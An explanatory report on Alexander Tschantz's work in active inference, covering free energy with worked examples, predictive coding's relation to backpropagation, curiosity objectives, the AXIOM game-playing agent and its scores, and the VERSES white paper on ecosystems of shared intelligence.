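# Alexander Tschantz on active inference and ecosystems of shared intelligence

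## Tschantz's career, and how active inference perceives and learns

Alexander (Alec) Tschantz is a machine-learning and neuroscience researcher who works on active inference, the theory that agents perceive, learn and act to maximise the evidence for their model of the world. Tschantz took a doctorate at the University of Sussex, based at its Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science, with the thesis *From Bayesian principles to Bayesian processes* (2023). The university's page *Alex Tschantz* lists Tschantz as an Associate Research Fellow in Informatics. Seth's web page *Research* lists work on active inference algorithms with Christopher Buckley, Tschantz and Beren Millidge among current projects. Millidge spent a year with the Sussex group while a doctoral student at Edinburgh and has written papers with Tschantz since 2020.

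By 2022 Tschantz had also joined the research lab of VERSES AI, a company that set out to build products based on active inference. Sakthivadivel (2022), a fellow member, listed Tschantz on the lab's staff that November, along with Millidge, Buckley and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who originated the theory. While at VERSES, Tschantz contributed to AXIOM, a game-playing agent, and to a twenty-author white paper on networks of people and machines that share beliefs.

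On 18 June 2026 the company announced that it would end all AI research and development. VERSES AI (2026) cited limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its products, and the time it would need to reach revenue. The company had spent four months seeking funding, a merger or a sale of assets without closing a deal. It also accepted Friston's resignation as chief science officer, without giving a reason for it.

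### Free energy in one example

Active inference starts from a generative model, an agent's probability model of how hidden states of the world produce what it observes. The model combines a prior (how probable each hidden state is before the observation) with a likelihood (how probable each observation is, given each state). For example, someone looks out in the morning and sees wet ground. Their prior probability for overnight rain is 0.2. The probability of wet ground is 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it did not, since somebody may have run a sprinkler.

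In this model, the overall probability of wet ground is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The surprise of seeing it is the negative natural logarithm of that number, 1.35 nats (the nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the correct belief after looking, as 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69.

This is easy with two hidden states, but with thousands of hidden variables, the sum used to get the 0.26 runs over every combination of their values, and no computer can finish it. Variational free energy avoids the sum. It is a score for any trial belief, equal to the belief's complexity minus its accuracy. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is the average log probability that the belief gives to the observation. Accuracy is negative here, so it is easier to add its opposite, inaccuracy.

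| Belief that it rained | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the prior, unchanged) | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 0.69 (the correct posterior) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 1.34 | 0.22 | 1.56 |

Keeping the prior adds no complexity but fits the wet ground badly. Jumping to 0.95 fits it well but adds too much complexity. Free energy is never lower than the surprise, and the two are equal only at the correct posterior. An agent that keeps adjusting its belief to lower free energy therefore approximates Bayesian inference without computing the intractable sum.

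Learning lowers the same quantity by changing the model. If the ground is wet most mornings, those mornings are less surprising under a model with a higher prior for rain. Acting lowers the quantity by changing what the agent will observe. Self-evidencing is the general term for acting and updating beliefs so that observations keep confirming the agent's generative model.

Self-evidencing yields purposeful behaviour only if the agent's goals are part of its model. Active inference represents these goals as prior preferences, which are probabilities the agent assigns in advance to the outcomes it wants. If a commuter assigns 0.99 to arriving dry, then arriving dry carries 0.01 nats of surprise and arriving soaked carries 4.6, so taking an umbrella keeps expected surprise low. The 0.99 expresses a preference rather than a forecast, but it is treated mathematically in the same way as the 0.2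 for rain.

So far this is only a way of describing things, and no experiment could refute it. Tschantz writes in the thesis that the free energy principle, the general argument behind active inference, has moved from empirical hypothesis into "unfalsifiable territory". On this view the principle is useful because it suggests specific mechanisms that people can build and test, and the mechanism for perception is predictive coding.

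### Predictive coding, step by step

Message passing computes beliefs by sending local summaries between the parts of a model. In the rain example, the prior sends the pair (0.2, 0.8) to the variable "rain", and the observation sends it (0.9, 0.1). Multiplying the pairs entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to one gives (0.69, 0.31). In a large model, each variable exchanges messages only with its neighbours.

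Predictive coding is the simplest case because it treats every belief as a bell curve and tracks only the centre, so its messages are plain numbers. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid predictive coding*, describe the usual stack of layers, in which each layer predicts the activity of the one below and the lowest predicts the sensory data. If all the bell curves have the same fixed width, free energy reduces to half the sum of the squared prediction errors, plus a constant.

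Suppose one hidden unit stands for the size of an object. The layer above predicts a size of 3, and the sensory reading is 5.

1. The unit starts at 3 and sends a prediction of 3 downwards.
2. An error unit subtracts the prediction from the reading and sends the difference, 2, back up. Another error unit compares the hidden unit with the prediction from above and finds a difference of 0.
3. The hidden unit moves by a fraction of the gap between these errors. With a fraction of one quarter it goes to 3.5, then 3.75, then 3.875.
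4. It comes to rest at 4, where both errors equal 1 and pull in opposite directions. Free energy has dropped from 2 to 1.
5. Now the connection weights change, each in proportion to the error at one end multiplied by the activity at the other.

The settling in steps 1 to 4 is perception, and step 5 is learning. The weight rule is Hebbian, so it uses only quantities present at the two ends of the connection. This locality is the main attraction of predictive coding as a theory of the brain, and the dominant learning algorithm in AI lacks it.

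### The match with backpropagation

That algorithm is backpropagation. A network computes its output from its input, layer by layer, and a loss function measures how far the output is from a target. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule of calculus, to find each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

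*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) reviews why neuroscientists doubt that brains use backpropagation. The correction to one connection depends on everything that happens downstream of it, and that information isn't available at the synapse. The backward pass also needs an exact copy of the forward weights. Whittington and Bogacz had found in 2017 that predictive coding, which uses a local learning rule, approximates backpropagation in simple layered networks. Millidge and colleagues extended the result to any computation graph, meaning any program built from differentiable steps, including programs with branches.

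The proof flips the network, putting the input where the top-level cause was and the target where the sensory data were. Every node in the graph gets an error unit. The input and target are held fixed while everything between them settles. Once it has settled, the error at a node equals the sum of the errors at the nodes it feeds, each multiplied by the slope of the prediction that connects them. The chain rule has exactly this form. At the output, the error is the target minus the prediction, which for a squared loss is the gradient up to its sign. Applying the rule node by node back from the output shows that every settled error equals the gradient that backpropagation would compute.

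The weight changes in predictive coding can differ from backpropagation's in both size and ratio, a problem the July 2020 text does not mention. In the earlier example, an input of 3 passes through one hidden unit to an output, both weights equal 1, and the target is 5. Backpropagation finds an error of 2 and prescribes a change of 6 (error times activity) for both weights. In predictive coding, the hidden unit settles at 4 and both errors end at 1, so the prescribed changes are 3 for the first weight and 4 for the second.

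Exact agreement requires the fixed prediction assumption, under which every prediction, and every slope that depends on it, keeps its value from the initial forward pass while the activities settle. In the example, the output error then stays at 2, the hidden unit reaches 5, and both weights get their updates of 6. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) include this condition when they state the equivalence in *Predictive Coding*.

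In *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, Rosenbaum (2021) tested a five-layer network without the condition, training it to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST set. Even after more than a hundred settling steps, only the last two layers had updates close to the true gradients, and the first two layers' updates were far off. The network still learned the digits about as well as one trained by backpropagation, so true gradients are evidently not essential on an easy task. On a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the loss kept growing and training failed.

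Millidge and colleagues tested their own version on three kinds of network:

- A small convolutional network, the standard design for images, classified house numbers (the SVHN set) and the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- A recurrent network with 256 hidden units read names letter by letter and guessed their national origin.
- An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory cell, predicted the next character in the works of Shakespeare.

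The paper plots accuracy over five random starts but gives no percentages. Both the predictive coding and backpropagation networks fall short of the best results of the time. Their curves are almost identical, as one should expect if the gradients agree, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but add little evidence that predictive coding is itself a good way to learn.

### Cost, realism and depth

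This agreement takes a lot of computation. One settling step takes about as much computation as a whole backward pass, and each update needed about 100 steps in the convolutional network and 200 in the LSTM. Millidge and colleagues conceded that on ordinary computers this overhead would keep such networks behind the state of the art. Rosenbaum used only 20 steps and did not freeze the predictions, and a training run still took 31 seconds, compared with 8 for backpropagation. In *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023), Zahid, Guo and Fountas worked out bounds on the running time of the variants published by then and found that none could run faster than backpropagation.

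Defenders argue that predictive coding should not be judged on serial computers, because every unit in the network can update at once from local signals, so a physical circuit might settle very quickly. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) claims a speed advantage in its title, though its introduction still describes the computational advantage as a matter of debate. An advantage on purpose-built circuits would not make the method any more efficient on the graphics processors that engineers have spent years tuning for backpropagation.

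The objection about biology is more serious, at least for people interested in predictive coding as a theory of the brain. Rosenbaum showed that with frozen predictions the procedure is algorithmically equivalent to a direct implementation of backpropagation, and asked why anyone should then consider it more biologically plausible than backpropagation. Without frozen predictions, the theory looks more like a brain, but the proof of equivalence no longer holds.

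Millidge and colleagues listed further problems themselves. Convolutional networks reuse one set of weights across the whole image, which breaks locality. Recurrent networks have to store an entire sequence before they update anything. Fifty rounds of settling would also take a brain far too long when something dangerous appears. On the last point, they replied that the world mostly changes slowly, so a brain may already be near the right answer when the next input arrives.

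Depth was a separate obstacle, and until 2025 nobody had trained very deep networks this way. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) found two causes. As layers are added, the signal in the initial forward pass vanishes or explodes, and the landscape of the settling problem stretches into long, narrow valleys where each step makes little progress. The 2020 paper had expressed the hope that this landscape was convex, a single bowl with no false bottoms, which would make settling easy to speed up. Innocenti and colleagues proved that it is convex for linear networks, but found that this helps less than one might expect, because the bowl can be so stretched that descent is still slow.

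Their method, μPC, repairs the forward signal by multiplying what each layer passes on by a fixed factor that depends on the network's width and depth. With that change, they trained residual networks (networks with shortcut connections that skip layers) of up to 128 layers. Accuracy reached about 98% on MNIST within 5 passes through the data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, in fewer than 15. Learning rates tuned on an 8-layer network also worked at 128 layers, which spares the user a compute-intensive search.

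Recognizing handwritten digits does not require 128 layers, so this result demonstrates stability but provides little evidence about the benefits of depth. The narrow valleys remain, and the networks used as many settling steps as they had hidden layers. With a single step, their performance got worse as depth grew. Innocenti and colleagues left to future work convolutional networks, transformers (the design behind today's language models), large datasets, and whether μPC saves any computation or memory over backpropagation.

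### A fast guess and a slow correction

Another way to reduce the computation is to start inference from an estimate close to the final one. There is reason to think human vision does something similar, since people recognise many objects within about 150 milliseconds, which leaves little time for repeated rounds of prediction and error. Standard predictive coding also doesn't store its results, so it processes a familiar image from scratch each time.

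Tschantz and colleagues add a second set of connections that run upwards, from data to beliefs. When an image arrives, one sweep through these connections gives every layer a first guess, which the ordinary downward predictions and error corrections then refine. Once the network has settled, the upward connections learn from the difference between the first guess and the settled values, using the same kind of local rule as the rest of the network. Machine-learning researchers call such a learned shortcut amortised inference, because it applies what the network learned from past inference to new cases.

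The experiments used MNIST and a network with layers of 784, 500, 500 and 10 units. With 100 rounds of settling, the hybrid classified digits no better than standard predictive coding. The difference appears when rounds are scarce, as Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, the preprint of the same study, reported:

| Rounds of settling | Standard predictive coding | Hybrid |
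|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fails to learn | Almost unaffected |
| 25 | Accuracy declines as training goes on | No general decline |
| 50 | Roughly level with the hybrid, then declines late in training | Holds up |
| 100 | Level with the hybrid | Level with standard |

In another run, the network could stop settling once its average error fell below 0.005, a threshold the authors call arbitrary. The number of rounds dropped over the course of training until the upward sweep alone was enough. The authors then trained a network on only the lower digits before switching it to the higher ones. The number of rounds had fallen towards zero, but it rose sharply at the switch. The network received no outside signal of the change. Its guesses were suddenly bad, so the errors were large and settling took longer.

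The slow part helps when training data are scarce. With 100 training images, 0.17% of the full set, the hybrid still classified well while the fast guess alone did poorly. The preprint attributed the guess's slow learning to recognition models needing more data than generative ones. The published version instead attributes it to the guess having to imitate settled values that keep shifting while the rest of the network learns. If the later explanation is right, some of the guess's poor performance on small datasets may come from how it learns in this model, and would not count against bottom-up recognition in general.

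These results come from one small network and one easy dataset. Accuracy was somewhat below the usual MNIST figures, which Tschantz and colleagues attribute to training the model to generate images and not just label them. The network also doesn't save computation at first. It learns to make the guess only from the results of the slow process, so the guess can't become more accurate than that process. The network therefore has to run the slow process before it can skip it, and run it again whenever the world changes.

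The shortcut has also been applied in psychiatry. Standard predictive coding has trouble explaining delusions that arrive as sudden, unshakeable revelations. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* proposes the hybrid model as a remedy, because that model's inference starts from a belief that earlier inference reached under similar conditions.

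## Choosing actions: exploration, reward and the AXIOM game-playing agent

Predictive coding covers perception and learning. For action, Tschantz turned to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but it has to find the reward by trial. It may never discover a better action if it always repeats the best one it knows, but constantly trying new actions leaves less time to collect reward. Many researchers handle this exploration problem by adding a bonus for novelty to the reward. Active inference is meant to be a neater solution, with a single quantity that covers both collecting reward and exploring.

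Until about 2019, most active inference programs solved toy problems with a few discrete states. In *Scaling active inference* (2019), Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues built an agent for continuous control, where states and actions can take any value. In Mountain Car, a simulation of an underpowered car in a valley, the agent visited more of the possible positions and speeds than an agent that only sought reward. It also learned to balance a pendulum and control a hopping robot in under 100 rounds of training, about a tenth of what the standard algorithm DDPG needed. But the rewards in those two tasks give guidance at every step, so the researchers switched off the exploration term, leaving ordinary reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world.

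### One score for earning and looking

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, put the two halves together in a score they called the free energy of the expected future. It is the divergence between the future an agent predicts under a plan and the future it prefers:

F(plan) = D[ q(o, s, θ | plan) ‖ p(o, s, θ) ]

Here o stands for outcomes, s for hidden states and θ for the parameters of the agent's model. The distribution q is what the agent predicts, and p is its model biased towards its preferences. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities given by two distributions, which is zero only when the distributions match.

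Suppose the bias affects outcomes only. Then p splits into a preference over outcomes, p(o), and a belief about states and parameters given those outcomes, for which the agent can use its own posterior. The logarithm turns the products into sums, and the score separates into two parts:

F(plan) = average D[ q(o | s, θ, plan) ‖ p(o) ] − average D[ q(s, θ | o, plan) ‖ q(s, θ | plan) ]

The first part is the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes. The second is information gain, how much the agent expects the outcome to change its beliefs. Lower scores are better, so information gain counts in a plan's favour. (Two equations in the paper's main text have signs the wrong way round, but its appendix has them right.)

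For example, a visitor spends two days in an unfamiliar town. The good café is on either the left or the right street, but it is closed today. The visitor can spend today buying coffee from a machine or reading a map that shows which street the café is on. The visitor's prior preferences are 0.49 for good coffee, 0.20 for machine coffee, 0.15 for each of the two possible map readings, and 0.01 for walking down the wrong street.

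| Plan for today | Surprise relative to preferences | Information gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine coffee | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Map, with no idea of the street | 1.90 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Map, already 95% sure | 1.90 | 0.20 | 1.70 |

Consulting the map is less pleasant than the alternative by 0.29 nats, so it is the better choice only while the visitor has more than 0.29 nats to learn. The two options are equally good when the visitor is about 92% sure of the street.

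### The algorithm and its tests

The agent that Tschantz and colleagues built works as follows.

1. It plays one episode with random actions and stores the data.
2. It trains several neural networks on different batches of the data to predict how each action changes the state. Another network learns to predict reward.
3. At every time step it draws 700 candidate plans, each 30 actions long, from a bell curve over actions.
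4. It runs the plans through the networks and scores them. It keeps the best 70, refits the bell curve to them and draws again, seven times in all. This search is called the cross-entropy method.
5. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan and then plans afresh. After each episode it adds the new data and retrains the networks.

The agent measures information gain by how much the networks disagree. It takes the uncertainty of their pooled prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. If all the networks agree that something is random, the difference is zero, so the agent has no reason to watch it. If each network confidently predicts something different, the difference is large.

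The authors tested the agent on four simulated environments:

| Environment | Reward | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Only at the goal | The same planner without information gain, and one that seeks uncertain predictions | Optimal after one trial, while the others on average failed |
| Cup Catch (swing a ball into a cup) | Only for a catch | The same two planners | All level after about 20 episodes |
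| Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner), running and flipping | At every step | Soft actor-critic, after 100 episodes | Substantially better |
| Ant Maze (a four-legged explorer) | None | Random actions | Covered more of the maze in 35 episodes |

Mountain Car is the best evidence for the objective, because the reward-only planner differs from the full agent only in the exploration term. The car has to back up one hill to gain the speed to climb the other, and random actions rarely get it there. In Cup Catch, random actions find the goal easily, which is how the authors explain the tie.

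The other comparisons are weaker. Soft actor-critic learns without a model of the world, and the paper notes that agents with a model already needed far less data. The active inference agent's lead on Half Cheetah is what one would expect from any good model-based planner, and the paper does not test its reward-only version there. In Ant Maze, the agent was compared only with random movement. Each curve averages five runs, or four for the maze.

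The agents also saw the full state of the simulated world, so they could be curious only about how the world works. They never had to find out a hidden fact, as in the example of the visitor's map. The authors therefore dropped the score's term for finding out such facts.

The preferences also contain a hidden setting, which is their width. They form a bell curve of width 1 around the highest available reward, so in Mountain Car a step away from the goal scores half a nat worse than a step at the goal. With a curve half as wide, the difference would be 2 nats, and the same amount of information would have less influence on the agent's choice. The programmer therefore still chooses how to trade curiosity against reward, much as someone who adds a novelty bonus has to choose its size.

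### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

Most active inference agents use a slightly different score, the expected free energy. It is the expected surprise of the outcomes relative to the agent's preferences, minus information gain. In the café example, this score gives the same numbers as the table because each outcome is certain once the café's location is known.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, found that the usual argument for expected free energy doesn't work. The argument is that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so, and must therefore choose plans with low free energy in the future. If that were right, curiosity would follow from self-evidencing without further assumptions.

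Variational free energy is complexity minus accuracy. When Tschantz and his co-authors extended it to outcomes the agent has not yet seen, the complexity term became the expected change in belief, which is information gain. The term stayed positive, so an agent that minimises this forward version is penalised for everything it expects to learn. Expected free energy gives the same term the opposite sign, and they showed that it equals the forward version minus information gain. On their reading, an agent that minimises expected free energy is curious because someone built curiosity into the objective.

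In the café example, the forward version scores the map at 1.20 for inaccuracy plus 0.69 for complexity, or 1.90. The machine coffee has a lower score, 1.61, so it is chosen however little the visitor knows. "Penalises exploration" is slightly too strong for this case. With exact inference and preferences over outcomes alone, the gain in accuracy offsets the complexity term, and the total is just the expected surprise. The forward version then neither rewards nor penalises learning, so it still gives the visitor no reason to read the map.

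Unlike variational free energy, expected free energy is also not an upper bound on surprise. It is normally lower than the expected surprise by the amount of the information gain, so an agent can improve its score by increasing the information gain, even if its outcomes match its preferences no better.

Some defenders instead derive expected free energy from the physics of systems that keep returning to a characteristic set of states, using a quantity called the Gibbs free energy. Millidge and colleagues reply that someone must then justify why agents would minimise the Gibbs free energy. They also concede that their result concerns models with discrete time steps. The theory began in continuous time, where there may be a principled origin for curiosity.

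I think a defender's most promising objection is that curiosity may follow from planning far enough ahead. The paper only sketches this objection, and I have put it in this report's terms.

 

An agent that plans over both days, and knows it will remember what it reads, can compare whole sequences of actions. Reading the map today and drinking good coffee tomorrow gives a total surprise of 1.90 + 0.71 = 2.61 nats, compared with 3.22 for two machine coffees. The visitor reads the map even without an exploration term, because the information leads to better coffee the next day. Millidge and colleagues suspected that the best exploration needs this kind of model, with linked time steps and explicit learning, and left it to future work. Such an agent would have a reason to seek information only when it is useful.

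Their own proposal was the free energy of the expected future. It makes an agent curious because the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes equals the expected surprise minus the spread of the predicted outcomes, so the agent gets credit for outcomes it can't predict. Part of that spread is information the agent would gain, and the rest is noise. In 2021 Millidge, Tschantz and others developed this into a general distinction between evidence objectives, which make preferred outcomes as likely as possible, and divergence objectives, which match a whole distribution of outcomes.

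The credit for noise is a drawback. Suppose the street map is a fake that points left or right at random, and the visitor knows it. Its expected free energy is 1.90, because the visitor learns nothing from it. Its free energy of the expected future is 1.20, the same as for the real map. This did not affect the 2020 experiments, where the reward model had the same amount of noise under every plan, but it could matter elsewhere.

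Unlike expected free energy, the score reduces to variational free energy once the outcome is known, so one objective can serve for both perception and planning. Still, the paper starts from the intuition that agents should bring about the future they prefer, and it leaves open which objective, if any, the free energy principle requires. To build a curious agent, a designer has to choose an objective that makes it curious, which bears directly on the white paper's claims about curiosity.

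### AXIOM: a world made of objects

Five years later, Tschantz helped build AXIOM, an agent that learns games from the pixels on the screen. The paper, *AXIOM* (2025), lists Tschantz, Conor Heins and Toon Van de Maele as contacts at VERSES. The agent uses no neural networks or backpropagation. Its designers instead gave it some assumptions about the world, namely that scenes consist of objects, that objects move in simple ways, and that they affect one another only occasionally.

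AXIOM builds its model from four mixture models. A mixture model represents data as coming from several clusters and infers which cluster each item belongs to.

- The slot model groups pixels by colour and position into as many as 32 objects.
- The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one falling rock applies to the next.
- The transition model keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or moving left, which all objects share.
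- The recurrent model links a situation to what follows. It takes in an object's position, its nearest neighbour and the agent's action, and predicts the next motion and the reward.

The agent starts with few clusters and adds more as it plays. If no existing cluster explains new data well enough to meet a threshold, it creates a new one. On its own, this process would produce a separate rule for every event, so every 500 frames the agent tries merging pairs of clusters in the recurrent model. It keeps a merger if the simpler model predicts rewards and motions at least as well on data that the model itself generates. For instance, after missing a ball at several places along the bottom of the screen, the agent can merge those events into one rule for the whole edge.

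To plan, AXIOM simulates 512 action sequences, each 32 steps long, and scores them by predicted reward plus information gain. Its designers set the balance between exploration and reward explicitly by multiplying information gain by 0.1.

### The scores

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple arcade games they designed with help from a large language model. Each agent plays 10,000 steps per game, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns without a world model, and DreamerV3, which learns one with neural networks. The table shows mean total reward over ten runs, with standard deviations.

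| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 |
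| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 |

AXIOM has a better mean than BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, ties for best in Aviate and Jump, and comes last in Cross and Drive. The paper's text says AXIOM matches or beats the other two in every game, but its table contradicts this. AXIOM's leads in Gold, Hunt, Fruits and Explode are large. When BBF and DreamerV3 played Gold and Hunt for 100,000 steps, BBF caught up in Hunt, DreamerV3 made no progress there, and both stayed below AXIOM's level in Gold.

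The last column is awkward for active inference because AXIOM's mean score rises in eight of the ten games when information gain is removed, although many of the differences are within the noise. Tschantz and his coauthors explain that collisions are informative at first, so an agent that seeks information keeps having them. But a higher score does not always mean better play. In Cross, where the player has to cross a busy road, the agent without information gain scores −7 because it gets hit a few times and then stops trying. The team expects information gain to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find, but these games were not designed to test that.

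Merging clusters mattered much more in some games. Without it, the score dropped from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. Giving the agent a hand-tuned distance at which objects interact raised its mean score in nine of the ten games. AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from its built-in assumptions about objects. The benchmark suits those assumptions because its games have single-coloured shapes, smooth paths and few interactions. AXIOM also received the full image, while the other agents received smaller versions. However, the same settings worked across all ten games, which is an improvement on earlier active inference models that researchers built by hand for one task.

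The model is also easy to inspect and edit. When the researchers changed every object's colour halfway through, AXIOM often treated the objects as new, and its score dropped before recovering. They could then set it to identify objects by shape alone, which prevented the drop in Explode but did not help in Hunt or Fruits, where good and bad objects share a shape. The new colours did not affect BBF, perhaps because it had learned so little by then.

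### The company's claims

VERSES advertised 60% better performance with 3% of the computing. The 60% figure is hard to interpret because a percentage improvement has no clear meaning when scores can be positive or negative. The 3% figure doesn't match the computing times in *AXIOM*, which reports about 30 minutes of training per game for both AXIOM and BBF, and 2.5 hours for DreamerV3. AXIOM therefore took about a fifth of DreamerV3's time and about as long as BBF.

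Even the 30-minute figure is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports 18 milliseconds per step for updating the model and 534 for planning with 512 sequences, the number used in the main tests. At that rate, 10,000 steps take 92 minutes, about half of DreamerV3's time by the same measure. AXIOM's clearest saving is in size, with at most 1.6 million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

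VERSES also cited validation by Soothsayer Analytics, a firm that became a reseller of VERSES software in June 2025, the month after the paper appeared. A reseller has a commercial interest in the result, so its endorsement is a poor substitute for independent replication. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) cites AXIOM's early learning curves as evidence of its efficiency but does not repeat the experiment. The code and the games are public, so other groups could run the comparison.

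Harder games are the more important test. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-engineered the assumptions about objects, and they wanted future versions to learn such assumptions from data before moving on to Atari or Minecraft. VERSES ended its AI research a year later, so others would have to do that work.

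## The proposal for ecosystems of shared intelligence

In December 2022 Tschantz and nineteen colleagues at VERSES posted a white paper on the direction they wanted AI research to take over the next decade. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, describe a network of people, machines and sensors that hold parts of one model of the world in common and update it together. They call the resulting collective ability shared intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

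1. Anything that persists can be described as gathering evidence for a model of its world.
2. Systems that do this are curious, because they need to resolve uncertainty.
3. Intelligence is nested, with able wholes made of able parts.
4. Agents that share part of a generative model can pool their beliefs.
5. So superintelligence will most likely emerge from a network of people and machines, and not from one large model.

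Even if the premises are all true, they don't establish the conclusion, because a single large model could reach the same level of intelligence before a network does. A single model also has parts that pass information to one another, and the human brain, the most familiar example of nesting, is contained in one skull. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* presents the network as the most likely route, but doesn't try to prove that a single model would fail.

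Their evidence for nesting comes from biology. For instance, a school of fish can sense a light gradient that no single fish can detect. This shows that some collectives are more capable than their members, but many aren't. They say that whether a collective is more capable depends on how its parts connect, and that each part should interact with only some of the others, which tends to make the parts specialise.

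### Does everything that persists gather evidence?

The paper applies the claim about persistence very widely, even to rocks. According to a footnote, a rock's interior "knows" that its surroundings are cooler than the melting point of rock. The claim comes from the free energy principle, which divides the world into a thing's inside, its outside, and a boundary through which they affect each other. For an animal, the boundary consists of the senses and the muscles. Under certain conditions, the most likely state of the inside tracks the most likely state of the outside, so one can read the inside as a belief about the outside.

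Tschantz had already helped to test those conditions. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, took about the simplest systems that could meet them: sets of variables that influence one another weakly and in straight proportion, with random noise added. They examined three requirements:

- There must be a Markov blanket, which means that anyone who knows the state of the boundary learns nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside.
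- There must be no solenoidal coupling between the parts. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates, like water going round a drain, instead of heading towards more probable states.
- The average flow, meaning the average direction of change given the state of the boundary, must describe what the system does.

The blanket usually fails because a past disturbance to the senses can leave traces on both sides of the boundary, and knowing the boundary's present state doesn't remove the resulting correlation. The remaining correlation is small when the couplings are weak. With one variable of each kind and every coupling at 0.1, the team's formula gives a value of about 0.005, and they accept the blanket as an approximation in such cases.

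Solenoidal coupling is harder to avoid because it grows in proportion to the couplings, not to their square. Removing it means cutting the direct links from action to the outside and from the senses to the inside, and making every remaining link between the parts equally strong in both directions. Living things do not meet these conditions, which would require an eye to influence a lamp as strongly as the lamp influences the eye.

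Even in systems with the right structure, the average flow predicted behaviour poorly. The team simulated systems with random couplings and compared the real path of the most likely outside state with the path that the average flow implies. The implied path drifted away, but the real path stayed in place. In another example, the system spirals towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. Averaging discards the system's history, which affects what the system does next.

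This was the second round of a dispute. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found counterexamples to an early formulation. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) answered in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* with a discussion of solenoidal coupling, which Aguilera and colleagues took into account.

Two published replies accepted the new mathematics. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the criticisms correct but not fatal, and proposes, as a conjecture, restating the principle in terms of whole paths through time. He concedes that the principle yields little of interest about linear systems. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, work out when limited coupling produces a Markov blanket. They argue that blankets should be common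 in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, but leave open whether real systems meet their conditions.

Both replies are reasonable, but they defend either a narrower claim or one that still needs a proof. Sakthivadivel, Heins and three of the four critics, including Tschantz, later signed the white paper, which still applies the description to everything that exists.

This objection does limited damage to the proposal, though. It weakens the claim to derive the design of AI from physics, but whether or not rocks update beliefs by Bayes' rule, a designer can still program a machine to do so.

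The white paper treats curiosity as emerging from self-evidencing, but Tschantz found in 2020, with Millidge and Buckley, that designers have to build it in.

### How agents would pool beliefs

Agents can pool beliefs without any of this physics, but they need a model they can divide among themselves. The white paper uses factor graphs. A factor graph is a diagram of a probability model that shows which parts must exchange messages. Each node is a factor, one piece of the model, such as the probability of wet ground given rain. Multiplying all the factors gives the whole model. Lines connect factors that involve the same variable, and messages like the (0.9, 0.1) in the rain example travel along them.

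The proposal can be pictured as one enormous factor graph in which each agent is a cluster of nodes. Messages within a cluster are the agent's own inference, and messages between clusters are communication. Agents can communicate only about factors they have in common. Two warehouse robots might share factors for what an object is and where it is, while each has a private factor for where its own camera is pointing. Either robot can then use what the other one sees.

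A message would have to contain:

- probabilities, so that the receiver can tell a confident report from a guess
- a label for the shared factor that it concerns
- its source, including an address in space

No agent could attend to everything, so each would select the messages from which it expects the most information gain. For example, a sensor might give the right answer two times in three, so that each positive reading doubles the odds. The expected information gain from a reading is 0.057 nats for a listener who is 50% sure, but about 0.003 nats for one who is already 98.5% sure. The second listener would probably do better to attend to some other message.

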